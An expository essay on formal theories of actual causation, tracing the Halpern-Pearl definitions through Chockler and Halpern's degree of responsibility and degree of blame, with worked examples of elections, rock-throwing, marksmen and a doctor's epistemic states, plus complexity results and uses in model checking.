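# Degrees of causality: from all-or-nothing actual causes to degrees of responsibility and blame

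## What makes one event an actual cause of another?

Actual causation, or token causation, is the relation between two particular events when one brings about the other, as when a match starts a fire or a single vote decides an election. Suppose that eleven people choose between two candidates by simple majority. Mr. B beats Mr. G by 11–0 in one election and by 6–5 in another. It seems right to say that the people who voted for Mr. B caused him to win in both elections, but less right to say that each of them did as much in the first as in the second. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004) compare these elections because existing theories of causation could not express the difference, given what they require of a cause.

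"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim about type causation, which relates kinds of events. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts it with the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused the cancer he got last year, which is about token causation. The first claim can be true even if something other than smoking caused David's cancer. Scientists mostly look for type causes, while courts usually need a token cause. A driver who sues over faulty brakes, for example, has to show that the brakes caused this particular accident. The question about the votes for Mr. B is also about token causation.

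### The but-for test

Hume wrote in 1748 of a cause that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Lawyers apply much the same idea in the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have occurred but for the act. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls it perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases. The test is easy to apply to the 6–5 election. If any one of the six had voted the other way, Mr. G would have won, so each of the six votes is a but-for cause.

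In the 11–0 election, switching any one vote makes the result 10–1 and Mr. B still wins, so by this test no vote is a cause of his victory. This is a case of overdetermination, where more factors were present than the outcome needed. In the textbook example, an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest as lightning strikes, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Chockler and Halpern concede that the test's result is not so bad for the election, since people do describe the cause of a landslide as somewhat "diffuse".

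The but-for test's result is harder to accept in the case of Suzy and Billy, which comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Both children throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. According to common sense, Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not. But if Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test, as does his. Philosophers call this preemption, in which one event brings about the outcome and prevents a backup from doing so. The same pattern arises in legal cases. *Causes and Explanations*, a 2001 conference paper by Halpern and Judea Pearl, describes two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns the house down before fire B arrives, and many juries would call fire A the actual cause even though fire B would certainly have destroyed the house.

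Legal theorists address the but-for test's failures with the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Halpern and Pearl instead keep the but-for test but let one apply it under a contingency, a hypothetical setting of other variables. If five of the other ten voters had chosen Mr. G, the vote would have been 6–5, and Mr. B's victory would have depended on each remaining supporter. Similarly, the bottle's shattering depends on Suzy's throw under the contingency that Billy doesn't throw his rock.

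If every contingency is allowed, the definition counts too many events as causes. Whether the bottle shatters also depends on Billy's throw under the contingency that Suzy doesn't throw, but his throw wasn't supposed to count as a cause. The definition therefore has to limit the contingencies, which requires a more exact description of what happened.

### Writing the case down as equations

A structural-equation model describes a situation with variables. The variables to be explained are called endogenous, and each has an equation that determines its value. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model and represent background conditions, such as whatever made Suzy and Billy feel like throwing rocks. A context is one setting of the exogenous variables. If no variable feeds back into itself, the context determines the values of all the endogenous variables, which can be found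 by solving the equations in order.

For the rock-throwing story, let ST be 1 if Suzy throws and 0 if she does not, let BT do the same for Billy, and let BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. The context settles ST and BT. With ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the simplest model has one further equation:

BS = ST ∨ BT

The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program. The right-hand side fixes the left, and never the reverse.

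An intervention is a change imposed on the model from outside. To find out what would have happened had Suzy not thrown, one replaces the equation for ST with ST = 0, leaves the other equations unchanged and solves again. This intervention is written ST ← 0. Billy still throws, so the bottle still shatters (BS = 1), and the but-for test fails as described above.

Halpern and Pearl define actual causation with equations that already describe causal influence. The equations express general knowledge, of the kind found in type-causal claims, and the definition uses it to identify the causes in one fully specified case. This may look circular, but Halpern and Pearl reply that they are not trying to reduce causation to something non-causal.

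The trouble with the simple model is that Suzy and Billy play identical roles in it. It fits the story in which her rock arrives first, and it fits equally well a story in which both rocks strike together, where one would happily call both throws causes. No definition could separate the children on this basis, because the fact that separates them is missing. Halpern and Pearl therefore add two variables, SH for "Suzy's rock hits the bottle" and BH for "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle":

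SH = ST

BH = BT ∧ ¬SH

BS = SH ∨ BH

Billy's rock now hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit. In the context where both throw, the solution is ST = 1, BT = 1, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1.

Halpern and Pearl themselves worry that the variables could be picked just to give the right answer. They consider letting BS take a third value, so that it records whose rock broke the bottle, but remark that this borders on cheating, because the answer would already be in the model. SH and BH are less suspect, since they record events that a bystander could see. A version with time-indexed variables, which track the state of the bottle from moment to moment, gives the same verdicts. *What caused what?* (2017), a paper on actual causation in networks of simple mechanisms, points out that this version avoids the objection that the variables were chosen to fit the answer.

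Causal claims still depend partly on the modeller. According to the journal version of *Causes and Explanations*, a causal claim is true or false only relative to a context in a particular model, and it can be true in one model and false in a closely related one. Halpern counts this as an advantage. People who disagree about what caused an accident often disagree about which description of it is right, and this approach treats their dispute as one about the choice of model.

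### The original Halpern-Pearl definition

The model is M, the context is u, the candidate cause is X = x and the outcome is φ. The expression (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in that model and context, and [Y ← y]φ means that φ would be true after an intervention setting Y to y. The candidate, which may be a single event or several together, is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions.

- AC1. (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The candidate and the outcome both actually happened.
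- AC2. One can divide the endogenous variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and find a value x′ for X and values w′ for W, such that:
  - (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′]¬φ. Under the contingency w′, changing the candidate removes the outcome.
  - (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z\*]φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z\* stands for actual values. Under the same contingency, with the candidate in place, the outcome still occurs, even after any of the variables in Z go back to the values they really had.
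- AC3. X is minimal: no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 keeps irrelevant events out of a cause. Without it, if dropping a match is a cause of the fire, then so is dropping a match and sneezing. AC2 is the main condition. The group Z contains the causal path from candidate to outcome, and W contains the remaining variables. Clause (a) applies the but-for test under a contingency. Clause (b) rules out contingencies that produce the dependence only by disturbing the path along which things actually happened.

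In the refined model, Suzy's throw counts as a cause of the bottle breaking. AC1 holds because she threw and the bottle broke. For AC2, W contains only BT, which is set to 0 so that Billy does not throw. If Suzy does not throw either, then SH = 0, BH = 0 and BS = 0, which satisfies clause (a). If she does throw, then SH = 1 and the bottle breaks. It still breaks if SH is reset to its actual value of 1 or BH to its actual value of 0, so clause (b) also holds. AC3 holds automatically because her throw is a single event.

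Similarly, when ST is put in W and set to 0, Billy's throw meets clause (a) but not clause (b). Clause (a) holds because the bottle survives if Billy does not throw. If he does throw, BH = 1 and the bottle breaks, but clause (b) also requires the bottle to break when BH is returned to its actual value. That value is 0, since Billy's rock did not actually hit. With ST = 0, BT = 1 and BH = 0, neither rock hits the bottle, so it stays whole.

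No other division of the variables makes Billy's throw a cause. His throw can affect the bottle only through BH. If BH is in W, its value is fixed, so his throw makes no difference to whether the bottle breaks. If BH is in Z, clause (b) allows it to be reset to 0, and the bottle then breaks only if SH is 1. But clause (a) requires SH to be 0, because otherwise the bottle would break without Billy's throw.

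The argument relies on an odd scenario in which Suzy doesn't throw, Billy throws with perfect aim, nothing is in the way, and his rock still misses. Chockler and Halpern note that this contradicts the story, and they mention a refinement of the definition that admits only "allowable" settings. One can defend the scenario as a way to represent the fact that Billy's rock never touched the bottle, which is the reason people give for not counting his throw as a cause.

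Under the definition, each of the eleven votes in the 11–0 election is a cause of the result. For any voter, we can put the other ten in W and switch five of them to Mr. G, and the remaining vote then decides who wins. In the 6–5 election, each of the six winning votes is a cause without any switching.

### Keeping to what actually happened

The original definition soon ran into a counterexample from Mark Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner dies if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C loads and fires a second gun. In the actual case, A loads, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner. A's loading should not count as a cause of the death, since nobody fired that gun. The original definition counts it as one because, if B had shot and C had not, the prisoner's death would have depended on whether A loaded the gun. Halpern and Pearl's updated definition of 2005 tightens clause (b) to require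 that the outcome still occur when only part of the contingency is in force. If C does not shoot and B still does not, the prisoner lives, so A's loading no longer counts as a cause.

More counterexamples followed, and in 2015 Halpern tried a different approach. When people explain why Suzy's throw was the cause and Billy's was not, they point to things that happened. So the modified definition forbids invented settings altogether. One may hold other variables at their actual values, and that is all. AC1 and AC3 stay as they were, and AC2 becomes:

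For some set W of variables and some value x′ of X, φ is false in the causal model M with context u when X is set to x′ and the variables in W are held at their actual values w. Formally, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.

Clause (b) disappears because it is now satisfied automatically. Suzy's throw passes the test if we hold BH at 0, its actual value. If she does not throw, SH is 0, BH stays at 0, and the bottle survives even though Billy has thrown. Billy's throw fails because Suzy's rock hit, so the bottle breaks whether or not he throws, no matter which other variables we hold at their actual values.

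*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) applies the same device to a bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and is refused. The bank would still have refused her if she had been a man, because it would have checked her score, or if her credit had been good, because it would not have looked. So neither her sex nor her credit passes the but-for test. But she did not in fact fail a credit check. If we hold that fixed and change only her sex, she gets the loan, so her sex was the cause of the refusal.

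A drawback of the modified definition is that no single vote is a cause of Mr. B's 11–0 victory, because changing one vote while holding the other ten at their actual values can't change the result. Switching five votes leaves him ahead by 6–5, but switching six defeats him. The causes of the win are therefore sets of six votes, and there are 462 of them. Halpern calls each member of such a set part of a cause, and suggests that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense. In the lecture slides *Actual Causality*, he offers another interpretation for a simpler case, in which two arsonists each drop a match that would have burned the forest down on its own. He says the fire had a but-for cause, namely that one or the other of them dropped a match.

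*What caused what?* objects to the sets of six because each voter in the landslide would belong to 252 separate causes, which multiplies the voter's causal power beyond necessity. It also objects that the size of the sets shifts with the margin. In a 10–1 win the causes are sets of five votes, and in an 8–3 win sets of three, although a candidate needs six votes to win in every case. The sizes do shift, but this counts against the definition only if a cause ought to be a set of events sufficient for the outcome. Under the modified definition, a cause is a group of votes just large enough that reversing them would have undone the result, and that group shrinks as the margin narrows.

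The objection about logical structure seems more serious. When a fire needs both the match and the lightning, the modified definition counts each as a separate cause. When either would have been enough, it counts the two together as a single cause. *What caused what?* argues that this is the wrong way round. Halpern regards it as arguably an advantage that the modified definition distinguishes the two cases, since the original definition counts the match and the lightning as separate causes in both.

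The modified definition also avoids a strange result that Jonathan Livengood found in the older ones. Suppose A beats B 17–2 and a third candidate, C, gets no votes. Under the original and updated definitions, the two people who voted for B are causes of A's victory, because if eight of A's voters had switched to C, a single B voter could have produced a tie by joining them, and would have secured A's win by staying with B. If C is not on the ballot, the two voters are no longer causes under these definitions. Under the modified definition, they are not causes with or without C.

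For most purposes, the three definitions give similar results. Halpern proves that a single but-for cause is a cause under all three, and that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the other two. The converse does not hold, since A's loading of the gun is a cause under the original definition but not part of a cause under the modified one.

None of these definitions allows anything between yes and no. In his slides, Halpern calls causality "a 0-1 notion", and in 2026 Urbaniak and colleagues still listed the absence of degrees among the limitations of existing formal accounts. The verdict is binary because AC2 requires only that some suitable contingency exist. For a voter on the winning side of the 6–5 election, the actual votes already meet that requirement, whereas in the 11–0 election five other people would have to vote differently first. The original definition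 counts both votes as causes without distinguishing them. The modified definition separates a cause from part of a cause, but it puts the 11–0 voter in the same class as a voter in a 7–4 win, where only one other vote would have to change. Neither definition measures how many other votes would have to change, which is the quantity Chockler and Halpern used to define degree of responsibility.

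## How do Chockler and Halpern turn a yes-or-no cause into a number?

Chockler and Halpern base an event's degree of responsibility on how many other things would have to change first to make it pivotal. An event is pivotal if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. In an election, for example, a vote's degree of responsibility depends on how many other votes would have to change before that vote decided the result.

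The formal version starts from the original Halpern-Pearl definition, with its division of the variables into Z and W and its contingency w′. The degree of responsibility of X = x for the outcome φ, in model M and context u, is:

- 0 if X = x is not a cause of φ in (M, u);
- 1/(k + 1) if X = x is a cause, where k is the smallest number of variables in W that take different values in w′ from the ones they actually had, over all the choices of Z, W, x′ and w′ that satisfy AC2.

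One can find the number by a search.

1. Check whether the event is a cause. If it is not, the answer is 0.
2. Look for a way to satisfy AC2 in which every variable in W keeps its actual value. If there is one, k = 0 and the answer is 1.
3. Otherwise try contingencies that change one variable, then two, and so on, and stop at the first that satisfies both clauses of AC2.
4. Let k be the number of changes in that contingency, and return 1/(k + 1).

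The number k leaves out the change to the event itself, which the "+ 1" in the formula counts. In the 11–0 election, five other votes and then the voter's own have to change before Mr. B loses. That is six changes, so the voter's degree is 1/6. Four switches would not be enough, because Mr. B would still lead 7–4 and no voter would be pivotal.

If Mr. B wins 1001–0, he has 500 votes more than the 501 he needs, so each supporter's degree is 1/501. In a 6–5 or 5–4 election, each of the winner's supporters is pivotal and has degree 1. When m of eleven voters give Mr. B his majority, each of them has degree 1/(m − 5). A supporter in a 7–4 win therefore has degree 1/2. Unlike the modified definition of causation, the measure distinguishes this voter from one in an 11–0 landslide.

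Voters on the losing side get 0 because no contingency makes them causes. Clause (a) requires the other votes to fall so that Mr. B would lose even if one of Mr. G's supporters switched to him. But then Mr. B would also lose if that person stayed with Mr. G, so clause (b) fails. Chockler and Halpern treat k as infinite in such cases, which is consistent with a degree of 0.

### A distance from being pivotal

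The number k is the smallest number of variables that would have to change from their actual values for the outcome to depend on the event. The formula converts k into a score that is 1 when k is 0 and falls towards 0 as k grows.

Each event's degree depends on its own distance, so the degrees need not add up to 1. The degrees of the eleven voters in the landslide sum to 11/6, and those of the six winning voters in the close election sum to 6. In Halpern's forest fire example, the lightning and the arsonist's match each have degree 1/2 if either would have been enough to start the fire, and degree 1 if the fire needed both. Halpern comments that the degree "does not act like probability at all", even though it lies between 0 and 1.

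Even lightning can have a degree of responsibility in this sense, so the term has little to do with moral responsibility. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a person's intentions and what else the person could have done. They concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, because the definition concerns when an action becomes critical, their word for pivotal.

Other formulas could also turn this distance into a number. Halpern titles the section on the definition in his book *Actual Causality* "A Naive Definition of Responsibility", and he suggests that in some contexts 1/2^k may come closer to people's intuitions than 1/(k + 1). A voter in the 11–0 election would then have degree 1/32 instead of 1/6. Both formulas rank causes in the same order, since both fall as k rises, but the claim that a voter in the 6–5 election is six times as responsible as one in the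 landslide depends on the choice of formula. The count also treats every variable as equally important, though one can give them different weights.

### Two answers for Suzy

In the simple model of the rock-throwing story, where BS = ST ∨ BT, Suzy's throw becomes pivotal after one change, which is that Billy does not throw. Her degree of responsibility is therefore 1/2. Billy's is also 1/2, because the equation is symmetric in ST and BT.

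The introduction to Chockler and Halpern's paper gives Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and Billy 0 when her rock arrives first. But their analysis of the finer model, which adds the variables SH and BH, gives Suzy a degree of 1. They put BT and BH in W and leave both at their actual values, so Billy throws (BT = 1) and his rock does not hit (BH = 0). With BH held at 0, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws. No variable in W has changed, so k = 0.

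This result depends on what counts as a change. If Suzy had not thrown, the equation BH = BT ∧ ¬SH would have made Billy's rock hit. Holding BH at 0 overrides that equation, but it doesn't count as a change because the definition counts only differences from the actual case, where BH was also 0. Suzy's throw therefore gets the highest possible score even though it wasn't pivotal, since the bottle would have broken without it. Chockler and Halpern write that a cause has a degree strictly between 0 and 1 unless changing it alone undoes the outcome, but their own example contradicts this.

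The contingency is again the strange one in which Billy's accurate throw misses. A modeller can exclude it by listing the allowable settings, which are the combinations of values that a contingency may use. If ST = 0, BT = 1, BH = 0 is not on the list, the nearest remaining contingency is the one in which Billy does not throw, and Suzy's degree goes back to 1/2. Halpern later replaced the list with a ranking of worlds by how normal they are. A contingency must then describe a world at least as normal as the actual one, and a world in which Billy misses may be less normal.

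Billy's degree in the finer model is 0 with or without the restriction. The argument that his throw is not a cause uses the same strange scenario, but in clause (b), where BH goes back to its actual value. The restriction does not block that step because it covers only the contingency and the two values of the candidate cause.

The answer of 1 for Suzy reflects what her throw did, while the answer of 1/2 takes account of the backup. If two more children had stood behind Billy, each ready to throw if the bottle was still whole, Suzy's degree would still be 1 without the restriction. It would be 1/4 with the restriction, because three other throws would have to be cancelled before hers became pivotal. Chockler and Halpern say in their introduction that the degree measures "to some extent whether or not there are other potential causes", which describes the restricted version well, but not the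 definition as they wrote it.

### Restating the count for the later definitions

The 2004 measure assumed that a cause is a single event, which is always true under the original definition of causation. Under the updated definition, a cause may need several events together. In *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014) therefore replaced the single event in the measure's definition with a set of events. k is still the number of variables in W that change value, and the events in the cause do not add to it. The values for the votes and for both rock-throwing models stay the same.

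An event's degree of responsibility can change with the definition of cause. In the story of the prisoner, A's loading of the unfired gun has degree 1/3 under the original definition, because it becomes pivotal after two changes (B shoots and C does not). Under the updated definition, it is not a cause, so its degree is 0.

The updated definition still produces some odd degrees. By this measure, a vote against the winner can contribute almost as much to the victory as a vote for him. In Livengood's 17–2 election with a third candidate, which Halpern discusses, each of A's supporters has degree 1/8, because seven others would have to move to B before one more defection made A lose. Each of B's two supporters has degree 1/9, because eight of A's supporters would have to move to C before one of B's supporters could stop A from winning by switching to C.

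The modified definition needs a different count because the number of changed variables in W would always be zero under it. In his lecture slides, Halpern pairs a cause that contains the event with a set of variables to hold fixed, choosing the two so that they have as few members in total as possible. If that total is k, the event's degree is 1/k. He doesn't add 1 because k already counts the event as a member of the cause.

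The new count gives the same values as the old one for the elections between Mr. B and Mr. G. In the 11–0 election, each vote is part of a six-vote cause, with nothing held fixed, so each voter has degree 1/6. In the 6–5 election, each winning vote is a cause by itself, so each voter on the winning side has degree 1. In Livengood's election, A's supporters still have degree 1/8, but B's supporters drop to 0.

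Suzy's degree in the finer model does change. Her throw is a cause by itself, but only if one holds BH at 0. One variable is changed and one is held fixed, so the total is two and her degree is 1/2. In the simple model, the smallest cause is the two throws together, with nothing held fixed, so the total is again two. Suzy gets 1/2 in both models, without any list of allowable settings, because holding a variable fixed now counts as much as changing one.

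Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, gives another version, which keeps the formula 1/(k + 1) but takes k to be the number of variables in the smallest suitable W, whether or not their values change. The paper attributes this version to the 2004 article, although that article's definition counts only the variables whose values change. The voters' degrees of responsibility are the same under both versions, but in the finer model Suzy's degree is 1/2 under Chockler's version and 1 under the original.

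### How hard the number is to compute

Counting votes is easy, but a model with hundreds of interacting variables may have an enormous number of contingencies to search. Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by difficulty. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Three classes matter for deciding whether something is a cause.

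- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which one can quickly check a proposed solution, though finding one may take very long.
- Σ₂ᴾ contains problems that ask whether some choice works against every possible reply. AC2 has this form, since it asks for a contingency under which the outcome survives every reset that clause (b) allows.
- D₂ᴾ contains problems that join a question of the Σ₂ᴾ kind to one of the opposite kind, where one has to show that no choice works. This is the form of a test for causes that may be sets, because AC3 also requires that no smaller set would do.

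One can compute a degree of responsibility by putting questions such as "is the degree at least 1/8?" to an oracle, which is computer scientists' term for an imaginary device that answers instantly. With n variables there are about n possible degrees, and each answer can rule out half of those that remain, so about ten questions are enough for a model with a thousand variables. The label FP^NP[log n] stands for tasks that a computer can do in a reasonable time with about log n questions to an oracle for NP problems. The labels for the other classes work similarly.

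Computing the degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations an agent thought possible, takes more questions. The answers about one situation do not affect what to ask about another, so one can submit all the questions in a single batch, marked by the symbol ∥. For the original definition, Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz classified the yes-or-no question, and Chockler, Halpern and Orna Kupferman classified the degree of responsibility in two-valued models. Chockler and Halpern proved some of the other results, and Aleksandrowicz and colleagues proved the rest. The tasks are complete for the following classes.

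| Definition of cause | Is it a cause? | Degree of responsibility | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, two-valued variables | NP | FP^NP[log n] | FP∥^NP |
| Original, any variables | Σ₂ᴾ | FP^Σ₂ᴾ[log n] | FP∥^Σ₂ᴾ |
| Updated, single-event causes | Σ₂ᴾ | FP^Σ₂ᴾ[log n] | FP∥^Σ₂ᴾ |
| Updated, causes of any size | D₂ᴾ | FP^D₂ᴾ[log n] | FP∥^D₂ᴾ |

In every row the difficulty comes from the yes-or-no question, and the number adds only a short series or a batch of such questions.

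The original definition becomes easier to apply when every variable has just two values. Eiter and Lukasiewicz had shown that in such models one can drop the resets from the original clause (b), which leaves only a search for a contingency. The updated clause (b) also requires checking every part of the contingency, which is hard even with two values.

The modified definition makes the yes-or-no question easier again. Halpern proved that the question is NP-complete for single events and D₁ᴾ-complete for causes of any size. D₁ᴾ is the class of problems where the answer is yes when one NP question has the answer yes and another has the answer no. His paper does not extend the analysis to degrees.

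These are worst-case results, but Chockler reports that computing exact degrees is also intractable in practice for all but very small systems. Engineers can instead set a threshold and look only for causes whose degree is above it. With a threshold of 1/4, for example, they never have to consider contingencies with more than three changes.

### Checking programs and building in redundancy

These systems are mostly computer hardware and software. In model checking, a program tests whether a system meets a specification, a formal statement of how the system should behave. The program treats the system as a graph of states, each labelled with what is true in it. When the system passes, engineers still want to know which parts of it the result depended on, because a system can pass for the wrong reasons if the specification is too weak.

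The usual check for this is a but-for test, which flips a value in one state and reruns the model checker. If the specification now fails, that state is "covered". Chockler describes a system in which one request is followed by three grants, and the specification requires every request to be eventually granted. Removing any one grant leaves two others, so none of the three states is covered. But each grant becomes pivotal once the other two are removed, so each is a cause with degree of responsibility 1/3.

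In Chockler and Halpern's general form of the example, the specification is "eventually p". If p is true in only one state, that state has degree 1. If p is true in three states, each has degree 1/3. In their experience, many states with low degrees are a sign that either the specification is incomplete, perhaps because p had to happen three times, or the system has redundant states.

When redundancy is the aim, the degree of responsibility also measures fault tolerance. A component with degree 1 is a single point of failure. When the three states have degree 1/3 each, the system can lose any two of them at once and still meet the specification. A designer who wants a robust system should therefore keep each component's degree of responsibility for its working low.

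Degrees of responsibility can also help engineers check circuits. In symbolic trajectory evaluation, many of a circuit's values start out as "unknown", and the engineer has to fill in enough of them to determine the output. According to Chockler, ranking the unknown values by degree of responsibility is a good way to keep the number filled in small. Only the order of the degrees matters here, so 1/2^k would work as well as 1/(k + 1).

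Verification also mostly avoids the difficulty over Suzy's degree. The models typically have no equations linking one internal variable to another, so there is nothing like BH to hold fixed against its equation, and k counts the values that have to change. If an engineer wants to say that only the first grant matters, Chockler advises adding variables that record the order of the grants. The same difficulty then arises for the first grant, because its degree depends on whether holding a variable fixed counts as a change.

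## How does degree of blame depend on what the agent believed?

Calculating a degree of responsibility requires knowing what happened and which equations hold, but people usually act without knowing all of this. If a doctor gives a patient a drug that kills him, her treatment may have degree of responsibility 1 for the death even though she did not know the drug was dangerous. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a second number, the degree of blame, which depends on what the agent believed.

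The doctor may be uncertain about the context, such as whether her patient has high blood pressure, and also about the equations, such as what the drug does to people with high blood pressure. To cover both, Chockler and Halpern define a situation as a pair (M, u) of a causal model and a context. An agent's epistemic state is a set K of situations the agent considers possible, together with a probability distribution Pr over them.

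Halpern notes that a single model would be enough if one of its background variables determined which equations hold. Two models are sometimes more convenient, such as one in which smoking causes cancer and one in which it does not. The probabilities usually represent the agent's own beliefs, but they can also come from statistics or something like a coin toss.

### The formula

The degree of blame of an action X ← x for an outcome φ is its expected degree of responsibility (dr):

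db(K, Pr, X ← x, φ) = Σ dr((M with X ← x, u), X = x, φ) × Pr((M, u))

For each situation (M, u) in K, we suppose that the agent performs the action, then multiply the action's degree of responsibility for the outcome by the situation's probability. The degree of blame is the sum of these products. The degree of responsibility is 0 in any situation where the outcome would not occur, so the degree of blame can't be higher than the probability, according to the epistemic state, that the outcome will occur if the agent acts.

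K contains the situations that the agent considers possible before acting. Chockler and Halpern use the agent's beliefs from before the action because they think someone who had no reason to expect an outcome should not be blamed for it, even if the action caused it. The agent may not have decided what to do at that point, so K can include situations in which the action doesn't happen. The formula therefore sets X to x in every situation.

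That step makes a difference in one of Halpern's examples. Three situations are equally likely:

- Lightning strikes a forest, the arsonist drops no match, and either would be enough for a fire.
- Lightning strikes, the arsonist drops a match, and either would be enough.
- Lightning strikes, the arsonist drops a match, and the fire needs both.

Halpern gives the match degrees of responsibility of 0, 1/2 and 1 in the three situations, which average to a degree of blame of 1/2. But the formula assumes that the arsonist drops a match in the first situation too, which raises the match's degree of responsibility there to 1/2 and the average to 2/3. The lower figure would suit an investigator who does not know whether the arsonist dropped a match, and the higher one an arsonist who is deciding whether to drop it.

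Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, leave the step out of their formula. They want to find out which team members are to blame when a plan fails, for example when roadworks overrun a deadline, so they look back at what people did.

### Suzy before she throws

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the formula with a version of the rock-throwing story in which Billy can also throw extra hard. Suzy's rock hits the bottle first if Billy throws normally, but both rocks hit at the same moment if he throws extra hard. Before she throws, Suzy considers four situations possible and gives each a probability of 1/4.

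When Suzy's rock hits first, her degree of responsibility depends on whether we allow the odd contingency in which she does not throw and Billy's accurate throw misses. The last two columns show how much each situation adds to her degree of blame with and without that contingency.

| Situation | Odd contingency allowed | Odd contingency not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Billy has already broken the bottle | 1/4 × 0 = 0 | 1/4 × 0 = 0 |
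| Both rocks hit at once | 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 | 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 |
| Suzy's rock hits first | 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 | 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 |
| Billy does not throw | 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 | 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 |
| Degree of blame | 5/8 | 1/2 |

The count for the modified definition of causation, which Alechina and colleagues use, also gives 1/2. The probability that Suzy's throw is a cause at all is higher, at 3/4, because it does not depend on how far the throw is from being pivotal.

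The first row adds nothing, since Suzy cannot cause the breaking of a bottle that is already broken. Chockler and Halpern write in their introduction that they "ignore" such situations, but their formula still includes the probability of these situations. If we left out the first situation and gave the other three a probability of 1/3 each, Suzy's degree of blame would be 5/6 instead of 5/8. Under the formula, she is less to blame because she thought the bottle might already be broken.

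### Ten marksmen

Responsibility and blame differ more sharply in an example that Chockler and Halpern credit to Tim Williamson. Ten excellent marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. Only one rifle holds a live bullet, the others hold blanks, and none of the marksmen knows who has the live one. The man who fired it has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the other nine have degree 0. But each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10, because each thought there was one chance in ten that his own shot would kill.

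A marksman may think that some of the ten rifles are more likely than others to hold the bullet. If the first marksman gives probability pᵢ to the i-th rifle, then relative to his beliefs, the i-th man's shot has degree of blame pᵢ. These beliefs can be wrong. If he is certain that his rifle holds a blank when it actually holds the bullet, his degree of responsibility is 1 and his degree of blame is 0. The values are reversed if he is certain that he has the bullet when another man has it.

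The marksman's degree of blame can also change with what he learns afterwards. Halpern notes that if the marksman finds out who had the bullet, his degree of blame, given his new beliefs, equals his degree of responsibility. With partial information, it may lie in between. For example, if he learns only that the bullet was in one of five rifles including his own, his degree of blame rises from 1/10 to 1/5.

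### Three epistemic states for the doctor

Suppose the doctor's patient had high blood pressure and died from a side effect that the drug has in people with that condition. Chockler and Halpern consider three epistemic states that one could use to judge the doctor.

The first is what she actually believed before the treatment. She didn't know about the side effect, so the drug kills in none of the situations she considered possible, and her degree of blame is 0. Halpern regards these beliefs as relevant to what she intended. An agent's beliefs before acting are also the ones to use when deciding whether to act.

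The second epistemic state is what she should have believed. A lawyer might argue that she should have checked the patient's blood pressure because the side effect is well documented. Given the result of that test, her degree of blame is high. Halpern suggests that this state may be more suitable for assessing liability. Her degree of blame still depends on how much we think she should have done. Suppose that three in ten of her patients have high blood pressure and that the drug kills everyone who has it. If she only had to read the literature, her degree of blame is 3/10, but if she also had to do the test, it is 1.

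The third is what she believes after the death. She may still think the patient could have died of something else, but she will now consider it more likely that the drug was the cause, so her degree of blame goes up. Halpern finds this state appropriate for judging an act in light of what happened, but it is less suitable for judging how reasonable the act was. A doctor who knowingly took a one-in-10,000 risk for a good reason would have a degree of blame of 1 once an autopsy showed that the drug had killed the patient.

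An example from Shafer (2000), in *Causality and Responsibility*, shows how much the degree of blame depends on when it is assessed. A farmer, Joe, sprays insecticide, which raises his neighbours' chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs $300. In Chockler and Halpern's model of the case, 20% of people catch a cold whether or not Joe sprays, 10% catch one only if he sprays, and 70% do not catch one either way. Before he sprays, his degree of blame for a given neighbour's cold is 1/10, which corresponds to $30 of expected damage. Once the neighbour has a cold, we can rule out the 70%, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3 and the damage is $100.

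If Joe has a hundred neighbours, paying each of them $30 costs the same as paying $100 to each of the thirty expected to catch a cold. Shafer prefers to pay everyone, through a class action, because nobody can tell which colds the spraying caused.

According to Chockler and Halpern, legal theories have treated all three epistemic states as relevant to responsibility. It can be hard to establish what someone actually believed. Halpern mentions, for example, that companies often delete emails to hide what they knew and when.

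### Ignorance that should not excuse

Shafer remarks that nobody would hold a child culpable for an injury caused by poking at a gun's trigger out of curiosity. Chockler and Halpern suppose that the child's father dies. The child then has a degree of responsibility of 1, but may well have a degree of blame of 0, since the child probably did not consider it possible that the gun would kill anyone. This result seems right, and we can calculate it from the child's beliefs without a full account of intention.

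But by the same calculation, anyone who did not think of the danger escapes blame, whatever the reason. Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe a driver who ran over a pedestrian after drinking several bottles of beer, and a doctor who was too lazy to read the warnings about a drug. Both believed they were acting safely. Judged by their own beliefs, they bear little or no blame, and the more overconfident the driver was, the less blame he bears.

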